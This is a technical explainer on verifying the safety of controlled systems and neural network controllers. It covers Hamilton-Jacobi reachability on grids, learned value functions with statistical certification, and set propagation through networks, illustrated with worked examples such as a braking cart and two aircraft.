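The value function is continuous and is the unique viscosity solution, provided that l and f are bounded and Lipschitz (they change at a limited rate as the state changes) and the inputs come from closed, bounded sets. Mitchell and colleagues contrast it with the function used in an older approach, which gives the minimum time to reach F. The minimum-time function often jumps at the boundary of the unsafe set, where accuracy matters most. It is also constant outside that set, so it can't be used to work out how a safe plant should stay safe.

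### One step on a grid

A grid solver starts with V = l at time T and works backward in steps of length Δt. The simplest update is

V_new = min{ l, V + Δt·H },

with differences between neighbouring grid points in place of derivatives. The value at a point depends on where the plant will be a moment later, so each difference uses the neighbour on that side. This is called upwinding. The cart's distance falls and braking lowers its speed, so both differences use the neighbour with the smaller coordinate.

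This example uses a grid spacing h of 0.5, a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds and the point d = 1, v = 2. Initially V = d everywhere, so the difference quotient is (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = 1 in d and 0 in v. This gives H = −2 and a new value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. In the second step, the quotient in d is still 1, but the neighbour at v = 1.5 has the value 0.85, so the quotient in v is (0.8 − 0.85)/0.5 = −0.1. Then H = −2 + 0.1 = −1.9, and the value falls to 0.61. The exact value is 0.62, the distance left after 0.2 seconds of full braking.

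The time step can't be too long, because information moves at most one grid point per step. For this scheme, Δt(v + 1)/h must not exceed 1, and here it is 0.6.

If the steps continue, the grid values settle at d − v²/2 − hv/2, where the last term is the numerical error. At d = 1, v = 2 the solver gives −1.5 instead of −1, and halving the spacing halves the error. On the cart the error is on the safe side because each update amounts to a linear interpolation between grid points, and V curves downward as v grows, so the interpolated value lies below the true one. Where a value function curves upward, interpolation overstates the margin and can classify an unsafe state as safe.

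Mitchell and colleagues use more accurate formulas that combine several neighbours on each axis, with a fifth-order approximation of the derivatives.

### Two aircraft

Their test problem is a pursuit game between two aircraft that fly at constant speed and altitude and can only steer. Only the pursuer's position (x, y) and heading ψ relative to the evader matter, so the game has three variables instead of six. With speeds a for the evader and b for the pursuer, and turn rates u and w, the equations are

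x′ = −a + b cos ψ + uy, y′ = b sin ψ − ux, ψ′ = w − u.

A collision is any state in which the pursuer is within a fixed radius of the evader, at any relative heading. Both turn rates enter the Hamiltonian H linearly, so the best choice for each player is always to turn at the maximum rate to one side. The evader's direction depends on the sign of y·V_x − x·V_y − V_ψ, and the pursuer's on the sign of V_ψ. The solver can therefore evaluate H at each grid point without searching over inputs.

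For identical aircraft, differential game theory gives exact points on the boundary of the tube. Mitchell and colleagues compared their numerical boundary with about 240,000 such points. The average error was below 3% of a grid cell's width, and the largest was about one cell. This is strong evidence for the method on a smooth three-dimensional problem, but most plants have no exact solution to compare with.

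They also computed tubes for a range of realistic speeds and turn rates and applied them to recorded flights from the air traffic control center in Oakland, California. The method raised an alarm when one aircraft was inside the other's tube. In about 1,600 cases, it caught every potential conflict and raised only three false alarms, even though it treated the other aircraft as a deliberate pursuer.

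### Hybrid systems

A tube for a hybrid system has to account for switches as well as continuous motion. Mitchell and Tomlin (2000), in *Level Set Methods for Computation in Hybrid Systems*, alternate between the two. They keep a set W of states, over all modes, that they have not yet ruled out. At the start, W contains every state that satisfies the requirement. Each round then has three steps:

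1. Find the bad states: those already outside W, and those where a switch that the control can't prevent may lead out of W.
2. Find the escape states: those where the control can trigger a switch that is certain to land in W.
3. In each mode, solve for the states from which the disturbance can drive the plant to a bad state before it reaches an escape state, and remove them from W.

If a round removes nothing, W is the largest set of states from which the control can keep the system safe. This is not guaranteed to happen after finitely many rounds.

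Their example has two aircraft and three modes. Both aircraft cruise until the controller orders an avoidance manoeuvre, and its only decision is when to do so. Each aircraft then turns 90 degrees, flies a semicircle, turns 90 degrees again and resumes its old heading. The computation converged after three rounds, in about 75 minutes on a workstation of the time, with some 90,000 grid points. The result for the cruising mode shows which positions of the other aircraft allow the manoeuvre to begin without danger of a collision. It also shows how to change the design, since a large enough turning radius removes the unbounded part of the unsafe region.

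The third step is a reach-avoid problem, in which one player tries to reach one set while staying out of another. Early equations for this problem contained jumps that made the numerical solution unstable. Mitchell and Tomlin solve smoother equations and correct the values after each step. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) later put such problems into a form that handles nonlinear dynamics and state constraints with good numerical behaviour. With the players' roles exchanged, the same method computes the states from which a controller can reach a goal while respecting constraints. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) defines the reach-avoid set this way.

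The braking cart with its neuron needs only one pass, because no switch leaves the braking mode. In that mode V = d − v²/2. Every coasting state with speed v inherits the final distance calculated earlier for a cart with that speed:

V = v − v²/2.

### What the plant allows and what the controller does

The cart now has two value functions, and they answer different questions. With a free control, the Hamiltonian takes the best input at every moment, and V shows whether any controller could keep the plant safe. With a learned controller π in place, there is nothing left to maximise, and the Hamiltonian becomes

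H = min over w of ∇V · f(x, π(x), w).

This V shows whether that particular controller keeps the plant safe. It can never exceed the first V, because the learned controller's input is always one of the inputs available to the free control.

| Starting speed at d = 5 | Free control, d − v²/2 | Neuron, v − v²/2 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 | the neuron stops the cart in time |
| 2.5 | 1.875 | −0.625 | braking now would save the cart, but the neuron crashes it |
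| 3.5 | −1.125 | −2.625 | no controller can save the cart |

Anyone who computes the free-control tube and reports it as a verification of the network would miss the second row entirely. The free-control tube is still useful for a learned controller, as the basis of a safety filter. The filter lets the network act while V is clearly positive and applies the maximising input when V approaches zero. At 2.5 metres per second it would let the neuron coast until the cart was slightly more than 3.125 metres from the wall, and then brake. (Some motion planners use a related value function to bound how far a robot can stray from its plan.)

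If the network is fixed and its measurements are exact, the solver only has to evaluate π once at each grid point, so a large network makes the computation slower but not otherwise harder. The theory requires the closed loop's velocity to change at a limited rate with the state. Networks with rectified linear or sigmoid activations meet this condition, but the cart's threshold neuron does not, so the calculation above treated the switch as a change of mode.

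### Controllers that see an uncertain state

So far the controller has known the true state. Suppose instead that the cart's sensor can overstate the distance by up to 0.1 metres. In the worst case the neuron brakes at d = v − 0.1, and the value while coasting falls to v − 0.1 − v²/2. This is positive only for speeds between about 0.106 and 1.894 metres per second. The sensor error therefore lowers the upper speed limit and also makes the slowest carts fail. For example, a cart at 0.1 metres per second starts to brake only when it touches the wall.

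Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, turn this reasoning into a general method called RoVer-CoRe. The controller receives x + e instead of x, where each component of the error e stays within a known bound. The error becomes a second input for the adversary, and the Hamiltonian is

H = min over w and e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e), w).

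The rest of the computation is unchanged. The minimum over e is hard to compute because a network can respond to errors in complicated ways. For simple controllers, such as a lane-following rule for a taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues compute it exactly. For a neural network, they use α,β-CROWN to bound the network's outputs over all possible errors, and let the adversary choose any control input within those bounds. This can only lower H, so the tube can grow but not shrink.

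In their main experiment with a network, a rover drives among obstacles in the dark at 1 metre per second and estimates its position from camera images. With the headlights off, the error bound grows by 0.1 metres per second in each coordinate and by 0.02 radians per second in heading. Switching on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses energy. Lin and colleagues verified a model predictive controller, which plans a short way ahead and replans continually, and a network trained to imitate it. The grid had 100 points each for two position coordinates, heading and time. Bounding the network took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and solving the equation took about 20 seconds.

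The network's tubes were larger than the original controller's at every time horizon. Lin and colleagues attribute this to both imperfect imitation and loose bounds on the network, so the difference in size alone does not measure how much worse the network drives.

Lin and colleagues also compared the method with random testing of the original controller. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each grid state, but missed many states that are unsafe according to the equation. More runs would probably not have helped much, because the estimates had stabilised after 1,000. Random testing plausibly missed these states because a crash requires errors that push the rover the same way for several seconds, and random errors tend to cancel. The equation also gives the worst-case error signal, which they used to produce runs that end in a collision.

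Finally, they used the result to control the headlights. For each state, they computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before it might enter a state where even perfect vision would not prevent failure. The resulting policy switches the lights on just before that limit.

In a simpler test with one obstacle and constant error bounds, Lin and colleagues compared their tubes with those of NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates whole sets of states through the network and the plant. NNV's tube had 1.86 times the volume of theirs for a horizon of half a second and 3.17 times for 2.5 seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took less than half a minute on a graphics processor. The comparison favours the grid because the plant has only three variables and because NNV computes a set meant to contain every reachable state, while a grid solution is only an approximation.

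The worst-case analysis can also be too pessimistic. It lets an adversary change e at any instant, so it covers a camera whose bias reverses many times per second as well as one with a constant bias. Mitchell and colleagues make the same point about uncertain parameters that in reality change slowly or not at all.

### What the grid costs

With 100 points per axis, a grid has 10⁶ points in three dimensions and 10¹² in six, which take 4 megabytes and 4 terabytes of memory at four bytes per value. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so halving the spacing multiplies the computation by 16 in three dimensions and by 128 in six. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues described systems with up to three dimensions as suitable for interactive work and those with four or five as slow but feasible. Sample-and-hold control adds dimensions for the clock and the held input. Some researchers replace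 the grid with a neural network that approximates V.

Faster hardware has sped up computation within these limits. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver for graphics processors that uses the standard fifth-order scheme. On a workstation, it computes the tube of the two-aircraft game in 8.9 milliseconds, or 112 times per second, with 51 points per axis. With 71 points per axis, about 360,000 in all, it does so 36 times per second. In 2000, Mitchell and Tomlin needed about 80 minutes for a version of the same game on a grid of similar size. On a small computer that a robot can carry, the solver computes the tube 35 times per second with 51 points per axis.

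Engineers have usually computed the tube once, before a mission, and stored it, but a stored tube becomes invalid if the wind, the road surface or the obstacles change. A robot that can recompute the tube many times per second can use its latest estimates instead. Weekly and Bayen demonstrated fast recomputation in a simulation of six quadcopters fighting wildfires in shifting wind, where the solver determined which aircraft could reach each place first. They have not yet tested a recomputed tube as a safety filter on a robot, which they call the most direct test of their proposal.

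Computation time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A four-dimensional game takes 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per axis and 222 milliseconds with 51. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for more than four dimensions and say of their own work that "we only move the constants".

### Numerical solutions and proofs

The theorem that V ≤ 0 marks exactly the unsafe states lacked a condition in its 2005 version. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, including Tomlin, one of the original authors, added it in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026). For each state and control input, the velocities that the disturbance can produce must form a convex set, which contains every point between any two of its members.

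The counterexample is the system x₁′ = u + w and x₂′ = 1, where the control u can be anything from −1 to 1 but the disturbance w can only be −1 or 1. The failure set is the single point (0, 0). A plant that starts at x₁ = 0 with x₂ negative has V = 0, so it is unsafe under the old theorem. The disturbance can keep x₁ very close to zero by alternating rapidly between −1 and 1, but it can't keep x₁ at exactly zero while u = 0. Once x₁ moves to one side, the control pushes fully in that direction. The disturbance can at best cancel this push, so the plant misses (0, 0).

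A second error concerns goals instead of obstacles. Some published theorems allow a goal set that includes its boundary and state that the control can reach the goal set wherever V is at least zero. Hirsch and colleagues give an example with V = 0 in which the disturbance can always prevent the control from reaching the goal. This error is more serious than the first, which only classifies a safe state as unsafe, because it classifies a state as one from which the control can guarantee success when it cannot.

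Both errors affect only states where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues say practitioners need not be immediately concerned. The missing condition holds whenever the disturbance enters the equations linearly and ranges over an interval, as in the two-aircraft game.

Numerical error is a larger problem in practice. The theorem is about the exact V, but a computer produces an approximation. Mitchell and colleagues state that their schemes aim for accuracy and that "the error may be of either sign". Mitchell and Tomlin had seen an error of the dangerous sign in 2000, when part of the unsafe region in their three-dimensional aircraft example grew as they refined the grid, which meant that some unsafe states had been classified as safe on the coarser grid. A standard grid solver is therefore not sound. This also affects the rover, because although bounding the network's output enlarges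 the exact tube, as Lin and colleagues intend, they then compute that tube with a standard grid solver.

Solver settings unrelated to the plant can also change the computed tube. Weekly and Bayen compared their solver with hj_reachability, the library that Lin and colleagues used. The results differed by four grid cells out of about 11,200 on the two-aircraft game, but on a four-dimensional pursuit game Weekly and Bayen's tube was 7.1 to 7.5% smaller. They traced the difference to how much artificial smoothing each solver applies and how each extends values beyond the edge of the grid. With both settings matched, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. This agreement is good evidence that neither program has a serious bug, but two solvers with the same settings can share the same error.

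A proven bound ε on the numerical error would restore soundness, because the user could treat every state with V ≤ ε as unsafe. Mitchell and Tomlin called such bounds crucial for proving safety and noted that nobody had developed them for their method. Mitchell and colleagues point to schemes from viability theory that guarantee an over-approximation of the unsafe set. These schemes locate the set's boundary only to within a grid cell, so they need a finer grid for the same accuracy, and they don't measure the margin outside it.

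## Neural approximations of the value function and the checks they need

A grid with 100 points per axis would need 10¹⁸ points to represent three cars, each described by two position coordinates and a heading. A neural network can store an approximate value function of the same nine variables in fewer than a million parameters. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) showed how to train such a network on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation itself, without solved examples. The trained network carries no guarantee, so researchers have developed simulation tests that give a statistical bound, which is weaker than a proof, on how many states the network wrongly marks as safe.

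### Training on the equation

The network takes a state x and a time t and outputs a value V(x, t). Training draws random states and times and adjusts the network to reduce the loss

|V(x, T) − l(x)| + λ · |min{ V_t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V }|.

The part before λ applies only at the final time T, when the value must equal the margin l. The part after λ is the residual, which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. The first part is needed because any constant below the smallest margin also satisfies the equation.

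The residual contains the network's derivatives, and so does the controller that comes with the value function, which at every state applies the input that maximises ∇V · f. A network of rectified linear units is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant on each piece and jumps between pieces. DeepReach uses the sine as its activation function instead. On the two-aircraft game, networks with rectified linear, sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations had mean squared errors about ten times as large. (The last two are smooth as well, so smoothness alone does not explain the difference.)

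The order of training also matters, because the value at an early time depends on the values at later times. Bansal and Tomlin first train on the final condition alone, for 10,000 iterations in the two-aircraft game. They then gradually extend the range of sampled times back from T over another 100,000 iterations. Each iteration uses 65,000 random states.

Training for 16 hours on the two-aircraft game produced an unsafe set with a volume error of 0.43%. Bansal and Tomlin then trained on the full six-variable version and reached almost the same accuracy in 17 hours. A nine-variable game with one pursuer and two evaders took 20 hours. Its solution included states from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Analyzing the aircraft in pairs misses these states. A ten-variable problem, in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle, took 25 hours.

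Training time grew slowly with dimension, but the six-variable test was easy because its value function was the same as before, written in redundant coordinates. The larger problems had no exact solution for comparison. Bansal and Tomlin attribute the training time to the complexity of the value function rather than the number of variables, and do not expect the method to avoid exponential growth in general.

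### Why a low residual does not bound the error

Training reduces the average residual, but the safe set depends on the sign of the value function V, which can be wrong over a large region even when that average is small.

The particle in the wind from the discussion of viscosity solutions shows how a network can have a small average residual but a large error in the value. The true value is 1 everywhere, but the function U = 1 + min{0, |x| − (T − t)} also satisfies the equation except at its kinks. A network could approximate U and round off the kink at x = 0 over a strip from −0.01 to 0.01. The residual would then be at most 1 inside the strip and zero outside it, so its average over positions from −2 to 2 would be at most 0.005. Yet 1.5 seconds before T, the network's value at x = 0 would be about −0.5 instead of 1. A narrower strip would lower the average residual further without reducing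 this error.

If the residual were below ε at every state and time, and the network met the final condition exactly, its value could be wrong by at most ε(1 + T − t). Training on random points doesn't establish that the residual is this small everywhere.

The particle's false solution is too cautious, but a real network can be too optimistic. Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, trained DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling. The version they used computes V as l + (T − t)·O(x, t), where O is the network's output, so the final condition holds automatically. The network still converged to a physically meaningless function that marked far too many states as safe. Feng and colleagues warn that this can happen even when the training loss looks low.

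### Finding the level at which failures stop

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, test a learned value function Ṽ against the controller derived from it. If Ṽ marks a state as safe, a simulated run from that state under the controller should avoid the failure set. Their procedure looks for a level δ above which this is true:

1. Draw N random states with Ṽ(x, 0) > δ. In the first round δ = −∞, so the draw covers the whole state space.
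2. Simulate the plant from each of these states, under the controller, until time T.
3. If any runs fail, raise δ to the highest learned value among their starting states and return to step 1.
4. If no run fails, report the set of states with Ṽ > δ as safe.

A successful run shows that its starting state is safe, because the true V is the best margin any controller can achieve. The procedure also works for a separately trained controller, since it needs only a value function to rank states and a policy to simulate. In practice it stops after three or four rounds.

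On the braking cart, the correction can also discard safe states. Suppose a network has learned the exact final distance v − v²/2 for carts that start at d = 5 under the neuron, except that its values are 0.1 too high above 1.9 metres per second. The failing speed with the highest learned value is 2, where Ṽ = 0.1, so δ rises to about 0.1. This removes all failing speeds, but also safe speeds below about 0.106 metres per second, where the learned values were correct.

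Lin and Bansal saw the same effect in a three-variable car problem when they deliberately stopped training early. The failures lay mostly near one heading, but the uniform correction δ rose to 0.37 and shrank the safe set at every heading. They then trained a second network to predict where failures occur and used it to divide the states into ten groups. Correcting each group separately made the safe set 35% larger. With a fully trained network for a nine-variable problem with three cars, the uniform correction removed 26% of the claimed safe set.

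### From samples to a probability

A round without failures does not prove that no failing state is left. Lin and Bansal bound the remaining fraction with scenario optimisation, a theory about how well a solution that satisfies N random constraints will satisfy new ones. The user chooses a violation level ε and a small probability β, and draws

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

states in each round. With probability at least 1 − β over the draws, at most a fraction ε of the reported set is then unsafe.

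For ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 2000 × (36.84 + 1), or 75,683 after rounding up. Lowering ε to 0.01% multiplies N by ten, while raising β to 0.001 with ε still at 0.1% reduces N only to 15,816. N therefore grows much faster when the violation level is lowered than when the confidence is raised. When Lin and Bansal drew a million new states from the corrected set for the three cars, about five in a million failed, far fewer than the 1,000 in a million that the bound allows.

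With this method, a single failing sample shrinks the safe set, however rare such failures are. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, instead count the failures and include them in the bound. If k of N runs fail, they accept any ε for which

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if a fraction ε of the set fails. With k = 0 it reduces to (1 − ε)ᴺ, and 36,823 samples are enough for ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶, about half as many as the earlier formula requires.

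Conformal prediction, which uses errors on a held-out sample to bound future errors, gives the same result. The safe fraction of the set follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, with mean (N − k)/(N + 1). The safe fraction of a fixed set is a single unknown number, so the distribution expresses uncertainty about it. Cutting off the lower tail of probability β gives exactly the ε from the sum above. For the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, so the safe fraction is at least 99.979% with 90% confidence. In the same problem, accepting a guarantee of 99.974% instead of 99.999% raised the certified share of the state space from 56% to 81%.

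Counting failures does not help much if the network ranks many failing states above safe ones. Lin and Bansal therefore retrain it to predict the margins seen in simulation, with a thousand times as much weight on errors that overstate safety. For a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, the original network yielded no certified set at ε = 0.01%. After retraining, they could certify 19% of the state space.

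### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits the fraction of unsafe states under the sampling distribution, which is usually uniform over the claimed set. It does not establish that any individual state is safe. The uncorrected braking cart meets a bound of "at most 1% of starting speeds fail", because its failing speeds cover about 0.52% of the range, but a cart that always starts at 2.005 metres per second hits the wall every time. At ε = 0.1% the test would detect the problem, since about 400 of the 75,683 runs would fail, but the bound would still permit a corrected set that extends to about 2.0019 metres per second.

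This matters most when the value function serves as a safety filter, because the plant then depends on the learned controller at the edge of the claimed set, where few uniform samples fall. A thin layer of failing states could cover the whole edge and still make up less than 0.1% of the set's volume.

DeepReach can include a worst-case disturbance in its equation, but both of Lin and Bansal's papers simulate a plant without one and leave worst-case disturbances to future work. Simulating one particular disturbance would not rule out failure, because a different one might still cause it.

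### Guiding the training with short plans

A better network loses less of its safe set in the test. Feng and colleagues improve training with estimates of V from model predictive control. From a sampled state, their method tries 100 random control sequences and keeps the one with the largest minimum margin. It then tries variations on that sequence, for ten rounds in all. Because V is the best achievable margin, the estimate can only be too low, apart from errors due to the finite time step.

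The training loss combines the residual with the difference between the network's value and these estimates. Training moves back from T and generates new estimates for every 0.2 seconds of the horizon, using the network's value at the end of each short plan. A final phase puts extra weight on states that the network classifies as safe but that are unsafe according to the estimates.

The table gives the percentage of the state space that passed Lin and Bansal's test with ε = 0.1% and β = 10⁻¹⁶.

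| System | Variables | DeepReach alone | Planning estimates alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 3 | 0 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Small racing car | 7 | 0 | 0 | 76.1 |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3 | 43.0 | 93.7 |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38.2 | not reported | 97.1 |

For the vertical drone, a grid solver gives a true safe share of 26.2%, so the combined method recovers nearly all of it. The other systems have no such reference value. The quadrotor's percentages look high partly because its failure set fills only about 3% of the state space.

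Dimension was a poor guide to difficulty, since the seven-variable car needed more data and longer training than the 13-variable quadrotor. With only 150,000 planned starting states instead of 300,000, the car's certified set was empty. Nothing was certified for either system when training did not extend gradually back in time. The experiments include no disturbances, so the percentages apply only to systems that follow their equations exactly.

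### Testing again during flight

In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) combine a coarse test before flight with a finer one during flight. In their simulated race, a drone must overtake an opponent and pass through a gate first. The problem has 12 variables. Before the race, they simulate runs from pairs of nearby starting states and record how far the two runs drift apart. They then reduce the safety margins to allow for this drift, which gives a conservative certified set.

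During the race, a drone outside this set may still be in a safe state. The program centres a ball on the nearest point of the set's boundary and runs simulations from 158 random states in the ball. If any fail, it shrinks the ball and tests a new sample, repeating until none fail. The learned policy flies the drone inside either certified region (the set or the ball). Elsewhere, a model predictive controller steers the drone towards the nearest one.

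The small sample allows only a weak bound, with ε = 10% and β = 0.001. Even with so few samples, the computation took 126 milliseconds per control step on average, longer than the 100 milliseconds between steps. The test before flight may also need more samples, because its proof bounds the drift at each time step separately, while the certificate relies on all these bounds holding at once. The 1 in Lin and Bansal's sample formula is the number of unknowns. Replacing it with 30, one for each of the 30 time steps, would raise the requirement to 739 pairs.

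Smith and colleagues state that their bounds apply to the sampling distributions, not to the states the drone meets in flight. They also leave certifying the repeated shrinking and testing of the ball of states to future work. This second gap is small, because a ball in which more than 10% of states fail passes any one round with probability at most 0.9¹⁵⁸, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. In 500 simulated races, the combined system succeeded more often than the learned policy or the predictive controller alone.

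### Monte Carlo estimates without a grid or a network

Molu, Renganathan and Cho (2026), in *HJ-Gauss*, compute the value at chosen states from random samples. They first add a small smoothing term to the equation, (ν/2)ΔV, where ΔV is the sum of the second derivatives of V. If the Hamiltonian were ½|∇V|², the substitution ω = exp(−V/ν) would turn the smoothed equation into the heat equation, whose solution is a Gaussian average of its starting data. With s seconds remaining, the value would be

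V(x) = −(1/c) · log E[exp(−c · l(y))], with c = 1/ν,

where y is normally distributed around x with variance νs in each coordinate. The computer can estimate this average from N random points, and the memory needed grows with N times the number of variables instead of exponentially.

Hamiltonians in reachability problems are not quadratic in this way. HJ-Gauss therefore sets c = 2H/(ν|∇V|²) at each state, so that the quadratic formula matches the current Hamiltonian there. It computes V, updates c and repeats. More iterations and more samples reduce two of the errors. A smaller ν reduces the error from smoothing, but the worst-case number of samples then grows exponentially in 1/ν. More computation does not remove the error from the quadratic substitute.

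Molu and colleagues propose reporting such results using a bound E on the total error. A state counts as safe if its estimated value is above E, unsafe if it is below −E, and undetermined otherwise. In three-variable pursuit games, the largest errors against a grid solution ranged from 0.70 to 1.35, and errors were concentrated near the zero level. The capture radius was 1.5, so no value can be below −1.5, and an error bound of 1.35 would leave almost the entire unsafe region undetermined. The method was also slower than the grid, taking 129 seconds for 15,625 points compared with 1.3 seconds for 91,125.

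The method's advantage is in high dimensions. A game with 15 rockets and 45 variables took about 13 seconds and 7.2 megabytes per iteration. Successive estimates differed by less than 0.1% at the end, so the iteration had settled, though not necessarily on the right values. Molu and colleagues therefore present this run as evidence of scalability, not certified accuracy. They drew the test states from a region 200 units wide, so few were likely to lie near the capture boundary, where the method is least accurate. They also certify a simulated flock of 100,000 starlings, but by solving a separate low-dimensional game for each group of birds.

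## Propagating sets through a neural network and its plant

Grid solvers make numerical errors of unknown sign, and the tests for trained value functions leave a small fraction of states unaccounted for. Set propagation avoids both problems. It moves the set of permitted starting states forward one control period at a time, rounding outwards at each step, so the resulting sets contain every state the closed loop can reach. If none of them touches the failure set, the closed loop is safe up to the last period computed. The hard part is keeping the sets small enough for the proof to succeed.

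### One control period

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the procedure that most of these tools share. For a network with sample-and-hold control, each period has four steps:

1. Take a set X that contains every possible state at the start of the period.
2. Compute a set U that contains every output of the network for states in X.
3. Enclose the plant's motion from any state in X under any constant input in U. This enclosure, the flowpipe, has to cover all moments of the period and not only its end.
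4. Compare the flowpipe with the failure set, and use its final slice as X for the next period.

Suppose a computer reads the braking cart's neuron every half second, and the cart starts at d = 5 with a speed between 1.5 and 1.9. At the first reading, v − d lies between −3.5 and −3.1, so the neuron outputs 0. The flowpipe for the first half second covers distances from 4.05 to 5, and the next period starts with d between 4.05 and 4.25. After four periods, d lies between 1.2 and 2, so v − d lies between −0.5 and 0.7. The output may now be 0 or 1, so the tool has to allow for both.

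At that moment every cart satisfies d = 5 − 2v. Carts faster than 5/3 metres per second brake, and slower ones coast. The two separate ranges don't capture this relation, so the tool must also track combinations that no cart can have, such as a distance of 1.2 metres with a speed of 1.5 metres per second.

Some of the real carts do crash. A cart moving at 1.9 metres per second keeps coasting after the reading at 2.15 metres and brakes only at 1.2 metres, but it needs 1.805 metres to stop. No sound method could prove this sampled cart safe, so the next calculation uses the original cart, whose neuron acts without delay.

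### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

The simplest set is a box, which stores one interval per variable. When carts with starting speeds between 1.5 and 1.9 begin to brake, the smallest box around their states has both d and v between 1.5 and 1.9. It includes a cart at distance 1.5 with speed 1.9, whose final distance would be

1.5 − 1.9²/2 = −0.305.

The box therefore doesn't prove that the carts are safe. But d = v when braking begins, so in the worst case a cart starts braking at distance 1.9 with speed 1.9 and stops with 1.9 − 1.805 = 0.095 metres to spare. A set that keeps the relation d = v proves these carts safe.

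A zonotope can express such relations. It consists of a centre plus fixed vectors, each multiplied by a symbol that ranges from −1 to 1. Two variables that share a symbol move together. Here a single symbol e is enough:

d = 1.7 + 0.2e, v = 1.7 + 0.2e.

Linear operations on a zonotope are exact, because a tool can apply them to the centre and to each vector. Other operations need an enclosure. The final distance is

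d − v²/2 = 0.255 − 0.14e − 0.02e²,

and a zonotope has no place for e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, the tool can replace it with 0.5 + 0.5e′, where e′ is a new symbol. This gives 0.245 − 0.14e − 0.01e′, which ranges from 0.095 to 0.395. The true range is 0.095 to 0.375, so the zonotope is slightly too large at the top but still proves safety.

Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of symbols, so they can store −0.02e² exactly and represent curved sets. CORA, a reachability tool written in MATLAB, uses them for networks. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) write in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that it does so because many operations on polynomial zonotopes take only polynomial time.

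A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I, and it encloses a function f if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in a given domain. Any polynomial approximation of f can serve as p, not only a Taylor polynomial. With e as the variable, a first-order Taylor model of the final distance is 0.255 − 0.14e + [−0.02, 0], and a second-order one is exact with I = 0.

In reachability analysis, the variables of a Taylor model are usually the starting state and the time. For any starting state, the polynomial then gives a small box that contains the plant's later state. Wang and colleagues call this a functional over-approximation. Polynomial zonotopes enclose only the range of the reachable states, because their symbols do not correspond to the starting state in this way. Functional over-approximations work better for large starting sets and long horizons, but polynomials in many variables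 take a lot of computation.

### Bounding a network, one neuron at a time

The weights and offsets of a layer form a linear operation, which zonotopes and linear bounds handle exactly. The activation function introduces the error. Take a neuron with the rectified linear activation (ReLU) whose output is

r = max(0, z), with z = 2x − y,

where x and y both lie between 0 and 1. Then z lies between −1 and 2. If z were never negative, r would equal z, and if it were never positive, r would be 0. Because z can have either sign, the neuron is "unstable" and needs an enclosure. With intervals, r lies between 0 and 2.

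A linear relaxation encloses the bent graph of the activation between two straight lines. For z between a < 0 and b > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph, and its equation is b(z − a)/(b − a). The gap between this line and the graph is greatest at z = 0, where it equals −ab/(b − a). Lowering the line by that amount gives a valid lower bound. With a = −1 and b = 2,

2z/3 ≤ r ≤ 2z/3 + 2/3.

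These bounds give a wider range than the interval, since they allow values down to −2/3. But they still depend on x and y, which matters once the output acts on the plant. Suppose the plant's next state is x − r/2. Intervals place it between −1 and 1. Substituting the two lines places it between (x + y − 1)/3 and (x + y)/3, and therefore between −1/3 and 2/3. The true range is 0 to 1/2.

The two lines need not be parallel. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, and the verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts α by gradient methods to tighten the bound the proof needs. With α = 1, the next state is at most x − z/2 = y/2, so the upper bound falls from 2/3 to 1/2, which is the true maximum.

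The lower bound is still −1/3, but splitting the neuron into two cases raises it to 0. If z ≥ 0, then r = z and the next state is y/2, which lies between 0 and 1/2. If z ≤ 0, then r = 0 and the next state is x. A plain linear bound for this second case allows x up to 1, because it leaves out the condition 2x − y ≤ 0. As *Closing the Loop* explains, α,β-CROWN includes such conditions through multipliers β ≥ 0. Here the condition implies x ≤ x − β(2x − y), and setting β = 1/2 turns the right side into y/2, so both cases give the exact range of 0 to 1/2.

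For a deeper network, a tool bounds each layer in this way and substitutes the lines back until the bounds refer only to the network's inputs. The calculation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Splitting every unstable neuron would make the result exact, but each split can double the number of cases. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a network is NP-complete even without a plant, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

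Wang and colleagues' tool, POLAR-Express, encloses activations with curves instead of lines. It uses Bernstein polynomials, which are weighted averages of a function's values at evenly spaced points. For the ReLU, such a polynomial never falls below the function, and the gap between them is again greatest at zero. At order 1 the polynomial is the upper line from the example, with a gap of 2/3, and at order 2 the gap shrinks to 4/9.

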